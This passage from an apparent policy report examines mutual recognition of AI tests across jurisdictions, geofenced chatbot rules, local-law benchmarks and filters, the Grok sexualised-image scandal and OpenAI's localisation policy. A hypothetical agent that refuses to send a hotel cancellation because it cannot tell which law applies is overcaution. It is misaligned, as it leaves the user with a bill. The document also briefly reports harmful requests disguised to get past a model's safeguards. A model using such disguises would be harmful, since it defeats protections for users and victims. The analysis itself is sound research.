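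The medical device annex also stalled. A progress report by the FDA and its partners shows that it was still in its transition period at the end of 2002, and it was not working in 2016 either. TACD, a coalition of European and American consumer organisations, had objected to the annex on principle. Its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) argued that the annex handed regulators' duties to private bodies in another country. It also warned that tying two regulatory systems together can make both harder to improve.

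The most instructive part of the agreement covers drug factories, where recognition failed at first and later succeeded. Regulators inspect these factories for good manufacturing practice, such as clean equipment and accurate records. The EU and the US never fully implemented the 1998 annex, so they ran pilot projects and amended it in 2017. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA spent five years assessing the authorities of all 28 countries then in the EU. The FDA accepted them in batches, starting in November 2017 and ending with Slovakia in July 2019.

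The two sides then extended recognition gradually. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) says that recognition for veterinary medicines began in 2023 with 16 member states, and that the FDA finished assessing the remaining states in May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case. The scheme still excludes human vaccines, and each side may inspect the other's factories at any time. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

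### The conditions for success

The three cases suggest four conditions for successful recognition, though each matters more in some cases than in others.

| Condition | Cassis de Dijon | Australia and New Zealand | EU–US agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar standards | A court examines the reasons for each barrier; EU law now sets common aims for many products | Both countries assume that their aims are equivalent | Unnecessary for most sectors, because the importing country's rules still apply |
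| Trust built by inspection | Not required | Long cooperation largely takes its place | Decisive for drug factories, and missing for electrical laboratories |
| A way to suspend recognition | None, but a member state can justify an exception | Temporary exemptions | Either side can suspend a laboratory or a whole sector |
| Carve-outs | Public health, public morality, consumer protection and others | A list of exempt products and laws | Blood, plasma and tissues; each side also keeps its own level of protection |

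Countries need similar standards to recognise each other's rules. They don't need them to recognise each other's tests, though similar standards can make testing agreements easier. When the EU and the United States agreed in 2004 to recognise each other's approvals of marine equipment, both already followed rules from the International Maritime Organisation, so a test against one side's rules was close to a test against the other's.

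The evidence for joint inspection comes mainly from drug factories. The FDA assessed the EU's national authorities one at a time rather than accepting or rejecting the EU as a whole, and importers benefited from the first acceptances while later assessments continued. The process took years, even though both sides had decades of experience inspecting factories.

The power to suspend recognition seems to limit damage more than it builds trust. Under the 1998 agreement, if one side doubts a laboratory's competence and the joint committees can't settle the matter in about three weeks, the laboratory loses its recognition at that side's request. When the EU suspended the electrical annex, telecommunications testing continued, but the suspension did not persuade OSHA to change its position.

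Exemptions let governments join a mutual recognition agreement without giving up the rules they care about most. A country with strict gambling laws can accept its neighbour's toasters but refuse its gaming machines. However, the Productivity Commission found that exemptions tend to accumulate when nobody is responsible for removing them.

The electrical dispute suggests a fifth condition. The regulator must have the legal power to rely on work done abroad, and preferably something to gain from doing so. Trade officials negotiated the 1998 agreement, but OSHA was accountable for injured workers. The FDA had more to gain, since not repeating inspections in Europe freed its staff to inspect factories elsewhere.

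### What countries could recognise for AI now

Countries could start by recognising audits of how a company manages its AI systems. Companies can already buy certificates showing that they follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In other industries, private certification bodies have long had networks for accepting each other's work, often without a treaty. But a certificate shows only that a company has procedures for testing and for handling complaints, so Washington's attorney general couldn't use it to find out how often a chatbot claims to be human.

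Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets an assessment body outside the EU certify AI systems under the Act if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The EU's 1998 mutual recognition agreement with the United States doesn't cover AI systems as such, so American bodies would need a new agreement or annex.

Even then, Article 39 would do little for the behaviour rules for chatbots. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. Providers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, and no outside body has to certify that a chatbot tells users it is an AI. OSHA's refusal to accept self-declaration suggests that a foreign regulator might give little weight to a provider's self-assessment.

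Tests of the models themselves are more promising, and government institutes have begun to run some together. In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. An international network of such institutes, launched in the same period, ran its first joint exercise on one of Meta's Llama models, testing its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. These exercises resemble the pilot projects that came before countries recognised each other's drug inspections. They let each institute see how the others work but did not oblige any government to accept another's results.

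Recognition would be easiest for narrow questions with measurable answers. A laboratory could run 10,000 conversations and report how often a chatbot claimed to be human, or how often it failed to give a crisis line to a user who mentioned suicide. The laboratory could also measure how often an age estimation system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. Colorado could then accept a British laboratory's measurements and still set its own maximum error rate.

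The laboratory would apply the rules of the place where people will use the system, as the German laboratory did with the American telephone. A laboratory in Singapore could test whether a chatbot complies with Washington's law, if Washington trusted the laboratory's staff to understand that law. To build this trust, testers from both places could examine the same system separately, compare their results, and repeat the exercise on a few systems each year.

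Such an agreement would be harder to maintain for AI than for drugs or telephones. OSHA's approved laboratories typically visit each factory two to four times a year to check that the product still matches the one they tested. A chatbot can change far more often than that, so the laboratory would need to keep sampling the live product. Test methods also become outdated quickly. An agreement that fixed a list of tests for five years would have the defect TACD feared, so either side should be able to add a test as soon as it finds a new danger.

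Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments have to trade off the risk of fragmented rules against the risk of arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules. Lancieri expects this to push countries with similar interests to form clubs, but also expects high stakes and conflicting interests to push countries towards isolation. Testing agreements seem a natural starting point for a club because each member keeps its own rules. They give companies little opportunity for arbitrage as long as every member's laboratories are equally strict.

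But the savings would be limited. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between the rules, which an agreement on testing leaves in place. A provider might avoid paying for the same test in 20 countries, but it would still have to make its chatbot comply with 20 sets of behaviour rules.

### Accepting a test without accepting the rule

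Two countries can accept the same test result about what a model does and still disagree about what it should be allowed to do. Suppose a laboratory finds that a chatbot criticises the Thai king in 40 of 1,000 conversations about Thai politics. Regulators in Thailand and Estonia could both accept that figure, but Thailand might treat each of the 40 replies as a possible crime, while Estonia would have no reason to object to any of them.

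The notation of permitted sets makes the difference exact. If jurisdiction j accepts a test from jurisdiction k, its permitted set P_j(x) stays the same, and j only lets someone else measure whether the replies fall inside it. If j accepts k's rules, then a provider based in k may give users in j any reply in

P_j(x) ∪ P_k(x).

The union symbol ∪ means the replies that belong to at least one of the sets. The provider can then use the reply that is lawful at home, limited only by the exceptions that j has kept.

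Recognition of rules could therefore resolve a contradiction that no test could. If the invented state of Delmar accepted Arden's rule on crisis lines, a provider based in Arden could give the number in both states. But people in Delmar would then receive what their legislators had voted to ban. Other providers would also have a reason to move to Arden, so Delmar's law would gradually cover fewer chatbots. This is Germany's objection to the liqueur ruling, and it is stronger for AI because an AI company can move its legal base more easily than a distillery can and still serve the same users.

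A test can also contain a hidden judgment about what a model should say. If a laboratory reports how often a chatbot mentioned a crisis line, others can check the count. But if it reports how often the chatbot responded "appropriately" to a suicidal user, it has already decided whether working through a safety plan is good care or unlicensed therapy, and Oregon and Connecticut might disagree about that. Regulators could avoid adopting such judgments by exchanging the conversations along with the scores, so that each could apply its own standard.

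Recognition of rules is still realistic where jurisdictions share a goal and differ only over how to achieve it. Washington could decide that the permanent label Connecticut accepts informs users just as effectively as a repeated AI notice, much as the European judges decided that a label on the bottle was enough. China and the EU are unlikely to recognise each other's rules on political speech, because each would claim an exception for the replies in dispute.

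## Can one model follow different rules in different places?

Mutual recognition of tests would leave every jurisdiction's behaviour rules in place, so a provider would still need a way to follow them all. One option is geofenced behaviour, in which the system estimates the user's jurisdiction before each reply and applies that jurisdiction's rules. Providers can already do this for simple rules, such as Washington's hourly notice to minors or the right crisis number for each country. Geofencing works less well when the rule depends on what a conversation means, or when the user is near a border.

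### Signals of a user's location

A provider rarely knows for certain where a user is. It can combine several signals, each of which fails in its own way.

| Signal | What it indicates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the user's internet connection seems to be | Usually right about the country, less often about the state, because phone and office networks may route traffic through another state |
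| Account data, such as a billing address | Where the user lives, or lived when they signed up | Doesn't change when the user travels; free accounts may have none |
| Device location | Where the phone is, often to within a few metres | Needs the user's permission; less precise on many desktop computers |
| The user's own statement | Where the user claims to be | Can be false, outdated or missing |
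| Language | Which language the user prefers | Many countries share a language, and many people live outside the country where they learned theirs |

The IP address is the natural starting point for locating a user because it arrives with every request. Device location shows more reliably which side of a state border a user is on, but a provider that required it from everyone would collect a detailed record of people's movements just to show some of them an extra notice. A phone could instead work out the state itself and send only that, much as California's Digital Age Assurance Act has phones send an age bracket.

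The right signal also depends on how the provider will use it. A user's stated location is good evidence of which country's pension law to explain. It is weaker evidence for lifting a restriction, because someone who wants a blocked answer has a reason to name a different state. Some people also hide their location, often for privacy, so no combination of signals will be right for everyone.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that a system could also consult legal agreements, since a provider's terms may name the law that applies. Such a clause can help with disputes over the contract, but a company usually can't use it to opt out of another state's consumer protection law.

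A user may be in one place and ask about the law in another. If a nurse in Ohio asks about a pension earned in Canada, the reply should explain Canadian pension law while complying with Ohio's behaviour rules. Even a perfect location signal would identify only Ohio, so the model has to identify Canada from the question.

### What models infer from language

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, an audit by Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh of Brown University, measured how often models infer the country from the language of a question that doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, pensions, workers' rights and similar subjects, and removed every clue to the country. One prompt was "unemployment insurance and its coverage".

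Wang and Suresh gave each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They ran the prompts with no system prompt, with one asking for a direct and concise answer, and with one demanding a single best answer. For each of the 2,520 responses, an annotator who could not see which model had written it recorded which country's rules it described.

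When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used US rules, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts used China's. The prompt's language mattered more than the developer's nationality. In English, the Chinese models used US rules more often than the American models (81.1% compared with 69.6%). All seven models showed the same pattern under every version of the system prompt.

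The models were more careful when they were not told to give a single answer. With no system prompt, the American models used US rules alone for only 29.2% of English prompts, and most of their other responses compared several countries or stayed general. Asking for a direct and concise answer made little difference. Requiring a single answer caused most of the change, so a provider that gives its model this instruction could make the mistake much more common.

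The audit covers only two languages, and its prompts contain less context than most real questions. A second annotator who checked 150 responses agreed with 83.3% of the labels. The audit doesn't measure how many people act on answers for the wrong country, though Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 report of accountants in Canada correcting AI advice that had applied US tax rules.

They recommend that a system ask for the user's location when the answer depends on it, or say at the start which country's rules it is describing. Repeated questions would annoy users, so a provider with a good estimate of the user's location could put it in the system prompt. The model could then begin its answer with "In Canada", and a user who meant somewhere else would notice.

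### What a small location error does

Even an accurate location test can be wrong about many of the people it places in a small state. Suppose a provider has one million users, 3% of whom are in a state with a strict rule, and its test is right 98% of the time both for users inside the state and for users outside it. The test would place 48,800 users in the state, but 19,400 of them, or about 40%, would be somewhere else.

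| | Really in the state | Really elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test says in the state | 29,400 | 19,400 | 48,800 |
| Test says elsewhere | 600 | 950,600 | 951,200 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 48,800 users whom the test places in the state, only 29,400 are there, or about 60%. Another 600 are there but the test misses them. If p is the share of users in the state and a is the accuracy of the test, the share of those placed in the state who are really there is

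pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The 60% figure assumes that the test wrongly places 2% of all outsiders in this one state, which is pessimistic for a test that assigns each user to one of 50 states. If the errors were spread evenly across the states, only about 400 outsiders would be placed in this one, and almost 99% of the users placed there would be there. The real number is probably between these extremes, because errors tend to cluster in neighbouring states and in places where large networks connect to the internet. The test misses 600 of the state's users in either case.

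Missing those 600 users matters most when their state requires or forbids something that other states don't. A missed user in Illinois might receive AI therapy that the state prohibits, and in California a provider might fail to alert the parents of a child at risk. Even if the test is right 98% of the time overall, it is likely to miss the same people every day, because the cause, such as an employer's network that connects through another state, doesn't go away.

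Applying the rule to the 19,400 outsiders does little harm if it only adds a notice, but more if it removes a service. A user in Utah whom the test wrongly places in Illinois could lose a depression treatment programme that Utah allows. If two states' rules contradict each other, the mistake can itself break the law. For example, a provider might wrongly place a Utah teenager in California and send the parents an alert that Utah may forbid.

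A provider can miss fewer users in a state by applying the state's rule whenever there is a reasonable chance that the user is there, but the rule will then also reach more people elsewhere. Suppose a more cautious test misses only 60 of the 30,000 people in the state but wrongly includes 10% of everyone else. The rule then reaches 97,000 outsiders, and only about 24% of the users placed in the state are there. This would be sensible for a rule requiring an AI notice but a poor choice for a ban on therapy.

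The wording of a law also affects how much accuracy it requires. Many clauses in the companion chatbot laws require only reasonable measures, a standard that a well-tested location system might meet. A criminal law against certain speech may allow fewer errors.

### Ways to apply local rules

Once the system has an estimate of the jurisdiction, a timer or a list of phone numbers is enough for the simplest rules. For rules about what the model says, a provider has four main options:

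- **Regional filters.** A filter checks requests and replies against the local rules, and blocks or replaces anything that breaks them.
- **System prompt rules.** The provider writes the local rules into the system prompt.
- **Retrieval of current law.** The system searches a database of laws and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can use rules that are newer than its training.
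- **Separately tuned versions.** The developer gives a copy of the model extra training for one country, and the provider sends that country's users to it.

A provider can change a filter, a prompt or a database within hours without changing the underlying model. A tuned version needs new training and testing, and the developer has to repeat much of that work whenever it replaces the base model. A provider can also combine these options, for example by using a system prompt to instruct the model not to recommend a treatment in Illinois and a filter to check its answers for such recommendations.

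### Early experiments with rules in the prompt

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, an early study of system prompt rules, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) wrote "safety configs", plain descriptions of what a model may and may not say, and placed one at the start of the system prompt. One config, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, ruled out alcohol. When they asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, a model with the config and five worked examples still wrote about cold beer and wine. A model they had trained to follow configs wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

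To train the model, they generated responses to the same requests under many different configs and ranked each response by whether it broke the config's rules and whether it answered the request. The model then learned from 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They wanted it to follow whichever rules the prompt contained, including rules it had not seen in training.

The method made the model more useful, but the model also broke the rules more often. For a small Llama model, the share of responses that were helpful and followed the config rose from 23.7% to 52.0%, while the share that were helpful but broke the config rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. For configs involving types of content that the researchers had left out of training, the first share rose from 14.7% to 42.8% and the second from 2.9% to 8.0%. The model had most trouble with requests that the rules allowed it to answer only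 in part.

These scores aren't a direct measure of legal compliance. Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, neither good nor bad, but a refusal can break a law that requires the system to give a crisis line. An 8% violation rate would also be far too high for most behaviour rules. The model was small even for 2024, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it works now.

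It also proposed that only authorised customers could submit a config, and that the provider would review it first, so an ordinary user could not switch off a rule. A provider that puts local law into the system prompt likewise needs to separate its own instructions from what the user types.

In *SAFEWORLD*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether retrieval helps. They wrote 2,342 questions involving the customs and laws of 50 countries. In some questions, the user was about to break a local rule without knowing it, for example by giving someone in China a green hat, which is offensive there. A good response would point this out. Other questions were harmless, and a good response would answer them without a warning. The table shows how often GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, mentioned the relevant customs and laws, and how often it gave the right type of response.

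| System | Share of relevant rules mentioned | Right type of response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo with retrieved rules | 40.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo with exactly the right rules | 50.7% | 33.2% |
| A small model trained for this task | 52.1% | 47.3% |

Retrieval barely helped, and even with the right rules in its prompt, GPT-4-turbo mentioned only about half of them. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain this, because Yin and colleagues had used GPT-4-turbo to write the list of customs and laws, which other models and people then checked. With extra training, the small model mentioned 52.1% of the relevant rules, up from 16.7%, and gave the right type of response 47.3% of the time, up from 27.8%. It was still slightly worse than GPT-4-turbo at citing only the relevant rules.

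### Noticing that a local rule applies

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that much newer models still show a gap between knowing a rule and applying it. The researchers selected 20 sensitive customs or laws in each of ten countries and had native speakers check them. For each, they wrote one short request that clearly involved the problem and five longer requests that mentioned it in passing. In Türkiye, for example, people consider it disrespectful to throw away bread. The short request was mainly about throwing bread away, while the longer ones mentioned that plan as part of a bigger task.

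Ten leading models noticed the problem in 83.2% of the short requests but only 49.9% of the longer ones, and every model did worse on the longer ones. A model's score on short requests was a poor guide to its score on longer ones. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini noticed similar shares of the problems in short requests (84.9% and 82.3%), but 64.4% and 42.8% in longer ones. A provider that tests its chatbot only with direct questions about local law could therefore overestimate how well the chatbot complies. Some of the gap may come from differences in the requests' length and framing rather than from failing to notice the problem.

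Legal problems, which included blasphemy laws, bans on insulting a monarch and limits on photography, were somewhat easier for the models to detect than problems with customs. In longer requests, the models detected 56.3% of the legal problems on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected 82.4%. Across all categories, the average was 69.5% for the United States, 37.7% for India and 38.5% for Türkiye. Geofencing that relied on the model itself to detect local problems would therefore work worst in some of the places where it could help most.

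The models in these tests had no list of local rules, but a provider could supply one. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that a list would help, though an older model's trouble using one is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that organisations had built or adapted for particular countries. Most detected fewer than 15% of the problems in longer requests, and the best, the South Korean model EXAONE, detected 30.0%. Size and general ability explain only part of these results. Another South Korean model, A.X-K1, scored almost as well as GPT-5.4 on a general knowledge test in Korean (82.4% compared with 84.6%) but detected only 7% of the Korean problems, while GPT-5.4 detected 75%.

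Some of the local models seemed safer than they were, because a low rate of unsafe answers means little if a model can't answer the question. The French model CroissantLLM gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of harmful requests that the researchers had disguised to get past its safeguards, but 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent.

These results show that training a model in a country's language is not enough to make it follow the country's rules. The local models' failures may not extend to a leading developer's own national version, because many of the local models were much smaller and came from other organisations.

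### Filters for local rules

A filter can work from the text of a local rule. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from 17 regulatory documents covering 13 jurisdictions, each in its original language. They used AI models to write requests and replies that broke or followed each rule, then tested how well filters could tell them apart. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect filter.

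The best filter was BabelGuard, which the team had trained for the task. It scored 0.97 on simple requests, 0.90 on requests disguised as professional or official business, and 0.66 on replies. It raised almost no false alarms on replies, but it caught only 49% of the violations. Without the text of the rule, its score on replies fell to 0.54. Eight of the 11 existing filters scored below 0.20 on replies, though most of the 11 received no rule to work from.

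The team designed the replies to be borderline cases, and individual human annotators agreed with the official label only 72.6% of the time. Some of the difficulty of labelling them therefore comes from the rules themselves. A filter can't reliably enforce Connecticut's limits on mental health services for minors if lawyers and clinicians disagree about where those services begin.

A filter may also enforce the same rule unevenly across languages. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) tested how Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answered questions in ten languages about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Copilot had an extra layer, apparently added in May 2024, that replaced answers about elections with a message saying it could not respond to the topic. The study found major inconsistencies in moderation between languages.

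Location is unlikely to explain these inconsistencies, because Stanusch and colleagues did much of their testing from the Netherlands and used Dutch network addresses where they could. The filters could have treated two people in the same Amsterdam office differently because they wrote in different languages. The companies may have changed their filters since then, but the result shows why a provider should test each local rule in every language that people in the jurisdiction use. For example, a filter for Washington that works only in English would not work for many of the state's Spanish speakers.

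### Keeping the rules up to date

*BabelSafe* takes several of its rules from documents that are not binding law. Its American sources are a voluntary risk management framework and Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its source for Canada is a bill that never became law, and its sources for Brazil and Turkey are also proposals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is acceptable for testing filters. But a provider that used the same list to run its product would enforce rules that nobody has to follow and miss every state law on companion chatbots.

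A working database would need each rule's exact text, its start and end dates, the products it covers and a lawyer's reading of any unclear terms. Some of these entries change at short notice, as Colorado's late rulemaking shows.

AI can do some of the reading. When Zhao and colleagues ran their extraction process five more times in five languages, two AI judges agreed that 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. But a process can repeat the same mistake in every run, especially if its source is wrong. A database built from the published accounts that misdescribe Connecticut's test for minors might have led a provider to block minors unnecessarily.

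Adding a rule to a familiar legal system seems fairly easy. Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of BabelGuard's first round of training and added them later, along with a few examples of the old ones. The filter then performed about equally well on old and new rules. The researchers describe adapting to a new legal system as an open problem.

Testing is likely to cost more than writing the rules. If a chatbot follows a rule in all n independent test conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 conversations therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Testing ten rules in each of 50 jurisdictions would take about 1.5 million conversations, and the provider would have to repeat many of them whenever it changed the model.

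Running that many conversations is feasible, but grading them is harder. Choi and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether responses had identified a local problem, and it agreed with human annotators 87.6% of the time. A judge that is wrong in one case out of eight can't measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, because its mistakes would far outnumber the failures. People would have to check at least the conversations the judge flagged and a sample of the rest.

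A provider can test rules that states share once, rather than separately for each state. Washington's and Connecticut's lists of banned techniques for manipulating minors are almost the same, so one set of test conversations could cover most of both. The provider would need separate tests only for the rules that differ and for the location system that chooses which state's rules apply.

### Travellers

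Travellers are a difficult case because different rules may depend on different facts about them. When a Utah teenager is on holiday in California, the network address suggests California and the billing address suggests Utah, and both may be right. If California's duty to alert parents depends on where the user is now, while Utah's limits on sharing messages depend on where the user lives, locating the user more accurately would not settle which rule the provider should obey.

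The provider could sort its rules by purpose. A crisis number should depend on where the person is now, because an American student in Estonia needs local help even if the account's other settings are American. An AI notice can also depend on current location, since the provider can switch it on or off at any moment. Age settings and parental controls are better tied to the account, because changing them at each border would be confusing and possibly dangerous.

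A user may also cross a state border during a long conversation. Someone might start talking to a companion chatbot on a train in Oregon and continue in Washington, where the notice must appear every three hours. The system would need to check the location again during the conversation and decide whether time spent in Oregon counts towards the three hours. Showing the notice as soon as the user enters another state would avoid that decision, with very little downside.

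### Agents that act in several jurisdictions

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as sending messages, buying things or filing forms, with little supervision. For an agent, the user's location is only one of the places that matter in deciding which rules apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists others, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people affected by its actions are. Which rules apply may also depend on the type of action. It is still unclear who should decide this, and the survey names legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates.

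Suppose a user in New York asks an agent to phone a supplier in California and record the call. New York generally lets one party to a call record it, but California requires everyone's consent if the call is confidential. An agent that followed only the user's local rules might break California law. It could comply with both states' laws by getting the supplier's consent before recording.

A chatbot's provider usually needs to find one jurisdiction for each user, whereas an agent's provider may need to find several for each action. If J(a) is the set of jurisdictions with authority over an action a, the action is lawful only if

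a ∈ P_j for every j in J(a),

where P_j is the set of actions that jurisdiction j permits. Geofencing loses much of its advantage here, because the agent has to satisfy all of these jurisdictions at once. It still helps a little, since the stricter rule applies only to actions that affect people in the stricter place. The New Yorker's calls within New York need not change.

The provider also knows less about the supplier than about its own user, because it has no account data or device location for the supplier. A supplier with a Californian area code may have moved to Nevada and kept the number. Some tasks affect many people other than the user. An agent that screens job applications for a company in Oregon may affect applicants in Colorado and Germany, which have their own rules on automated decisions, even if the agent never contacts anyone outside Oregon.

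*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes giving agents regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law to consult while they work, and instructions for deciding which law applies. It also calls for tests of whether agents choose the right law. The experiments described above didn't test this. Choi and colleagues examined single text replies, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether filters could recognise unlawful conduct in written text, without having an agent carry out any actions.

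Actions are easier to control than speech in one respect, because an agent needs specific tools to carry them out. A provider could program the recording tool to stay off until the agent has logged the other person's consent, or require the user's approval before the agent sends money abroad. Ordinary software can enforce these checks every time, even if the model misunderstands the law. However, the checks work only for problems the provider has foreseen. Stopping halfway through a task can also cause harm. If an agent books a hotel and then refuses to send the cancellation notice because it can't tell which country's rules apply, the user may have to pay for the room.

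## How have AI companies adapted to local law, and where should they refuse?

AI agents and image generators can affect people in places their users have never visited. In January 2026, a scandal over the chatbot Grok showed how little a user's location can matter. A month later, OpenAI published a policy on adapting ChatGPT to individual countries. The policy raises the harder problem of laws that a provider may have good reason to disobey.

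### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available in his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could make Grok alter photos of real people by typing a short request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users altered photos to show children undressed and in sexualised positions. It cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

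Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines prepared to follow, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. California opened an investigation, Britain and the EU examined possible breaches of their online safety laws, and France and India issued warnings. At first, journalists who asked about the problem received only the reply "legacy media lies". On 14 January, the company announced two main changes:

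- The Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including paying subscribers.
- Grok would geoblock content that was illegal in a particular place, so users there could not generate it.

The first change applies worldwide, and the second applies only in certain places. The company also limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers so that it could hold people accountable for abuse.

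The changes did not cover every way of reaching the tool. On 15 January, the Associated Press found that people without a subscription could still edit images with the "Edit image" button on X, and on Grok's own website and app. Users with a free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis, though this doesn't show that anyone broke Californian law, since a picture of an invented person in a bikini is usually legal. The test shows that a rule attached to one product leaves the others unchanged, even when they all use the same model.

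A geoblock has a deeper weakness for this kind of image, because it depends on where the user is, while the harm depends on who is in the picture and who sees it. Suppose someone in a country with no relevant law edits a photo of a woman in Jakarta to undress her and posts it on X. A geoblock for Indonesia would not stop this, though her neighbours could see the result within minutes. The worldwide bar would stop it, and users would lose very little, since there are few good reasons to edit a real person into underwear without their consent. A clothing shop might lose a useful way to show customers how a swimsuit would look on them, but it could ask for an exception based on consent.

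### What regulators did next

The blocks took effect much faster than the investigations. X announced its changes within days of the blocks, but it was also under pressure from Britain and California at the time, so the blocks may not have been the only cause. They also cut off every use of Grok, including harmless ones.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, said in January that its inquiry would continue. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. This suggests that the company had not removed much of what the tool had already produced. It doesn't by itself show that the January bar had stopped working, because hosting an old image is a different failure from generating a new one.

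In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In mid-October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation, nine months after the scandal. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) gives more attention to the update's other subject, X's handling of hate and terrorist content. X had begun responding to reports faster, but Ofcom was still worried.

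An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only needed to enforce the Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's investigation of Grok tests that law. Vergnolle worries that if regulators can't enforce it against child sexual abuse, which almost nobody defends, they have little chance with more disputed content. A specific ban has an advantage over a general duty to manage risk, because a regulator has to prove only what the tool does, not that the company's precautions were inadequate.

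### OpenAI's plans for Estonia and the Emirates

The governments that objected to Grok were trying to prevent an obvious harm to people, but OpenAI's policy also has to deal with governments that want to protect themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the country's curriculum and teaching methods. This is the least controversial kind of localisation, since it helps students with their own courses without restricting speech.

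On the same day, Semafor reported on the planned version for the United Arab Emirates, which OpenAI was developing with G42, an Abu Dhabi company. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would express political views consistent with the monarchy's. The details were not final, and this account does not show that OpenAI agreed to do so.

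OpenAI has financial reasons to stay on good terms with the Emirates. An investment company backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Semafor expected the country to be important again as OpenAI sought a further $50 billion. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and the government's national security adviser. These ties make the exact wording of OpenAI's rules more important, though they don't show that OpenAI would bend those rules.

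### What the two texts promise

The February policy builds on the October 2025 edition of the OpenAI Model Spec, but the two differ on whether a local law can change how the model presents facts.

| Subject | Model Spec, October 2025 | Localisation policy, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Never, in any deployment | Never, in any deployment |
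| Balance of facts in ChatGPT | Localisation must not override the objectivity rule, "except as it relates to legal compliance" | Localisation may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts; no exception for law |
| Content left out because of a law | The model tells the user in each response what type of information is missing and why | The same |
| Content added because of a law | The model identifies it | The same |

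The exception in the Model Spec could matter a lot, because governments usually impose political demands through law. The February policy alone implies that no government could make ChatGPT slant its account of a war or an election, but under the Model Spec a government might be able to if it passed a law first. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated that it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, again without mentioning the exception.

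OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since October 2025. The Chinese developer site CSDN hosts a copy, with a partial translation, of what appears to be the December 2025 edition, and it still contains the exception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the main changes in the edition of 18 August 2026, which concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities. The exception has probably survived, since none of these changes concerns localisation, but the notes also mention unspecified small changes, so this isn't certain.

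### If a law required slanted facts

Suppose a country passes a law that requires every chatbot to describe a disputed election as fair. ChatGPT could respond in at least three ways:

1. It could state as a fact that the election was fair. This would break the February policy. The exception in the Model Spec might allow it, although another part of the Model Spec tells the model not to undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, even when it changes a response to comply with local law.
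2. It could give the official account and tell the user that the law requires it to do so. Both texts provide for labelled additions of this kind.
3. It could decline to discuss the election and say that a law is the reason. This would keep the promise about omissions, but it might not satisfy a law that requires the statement.

The second response seems to fit the two texts best. But a government that wanted people to believe its account would probably dislike the label and could ban that too. The law and OpenAI's promise would then contradict each other in the strict sense, and OpenAI would have to break one of them or stop offering the product there.

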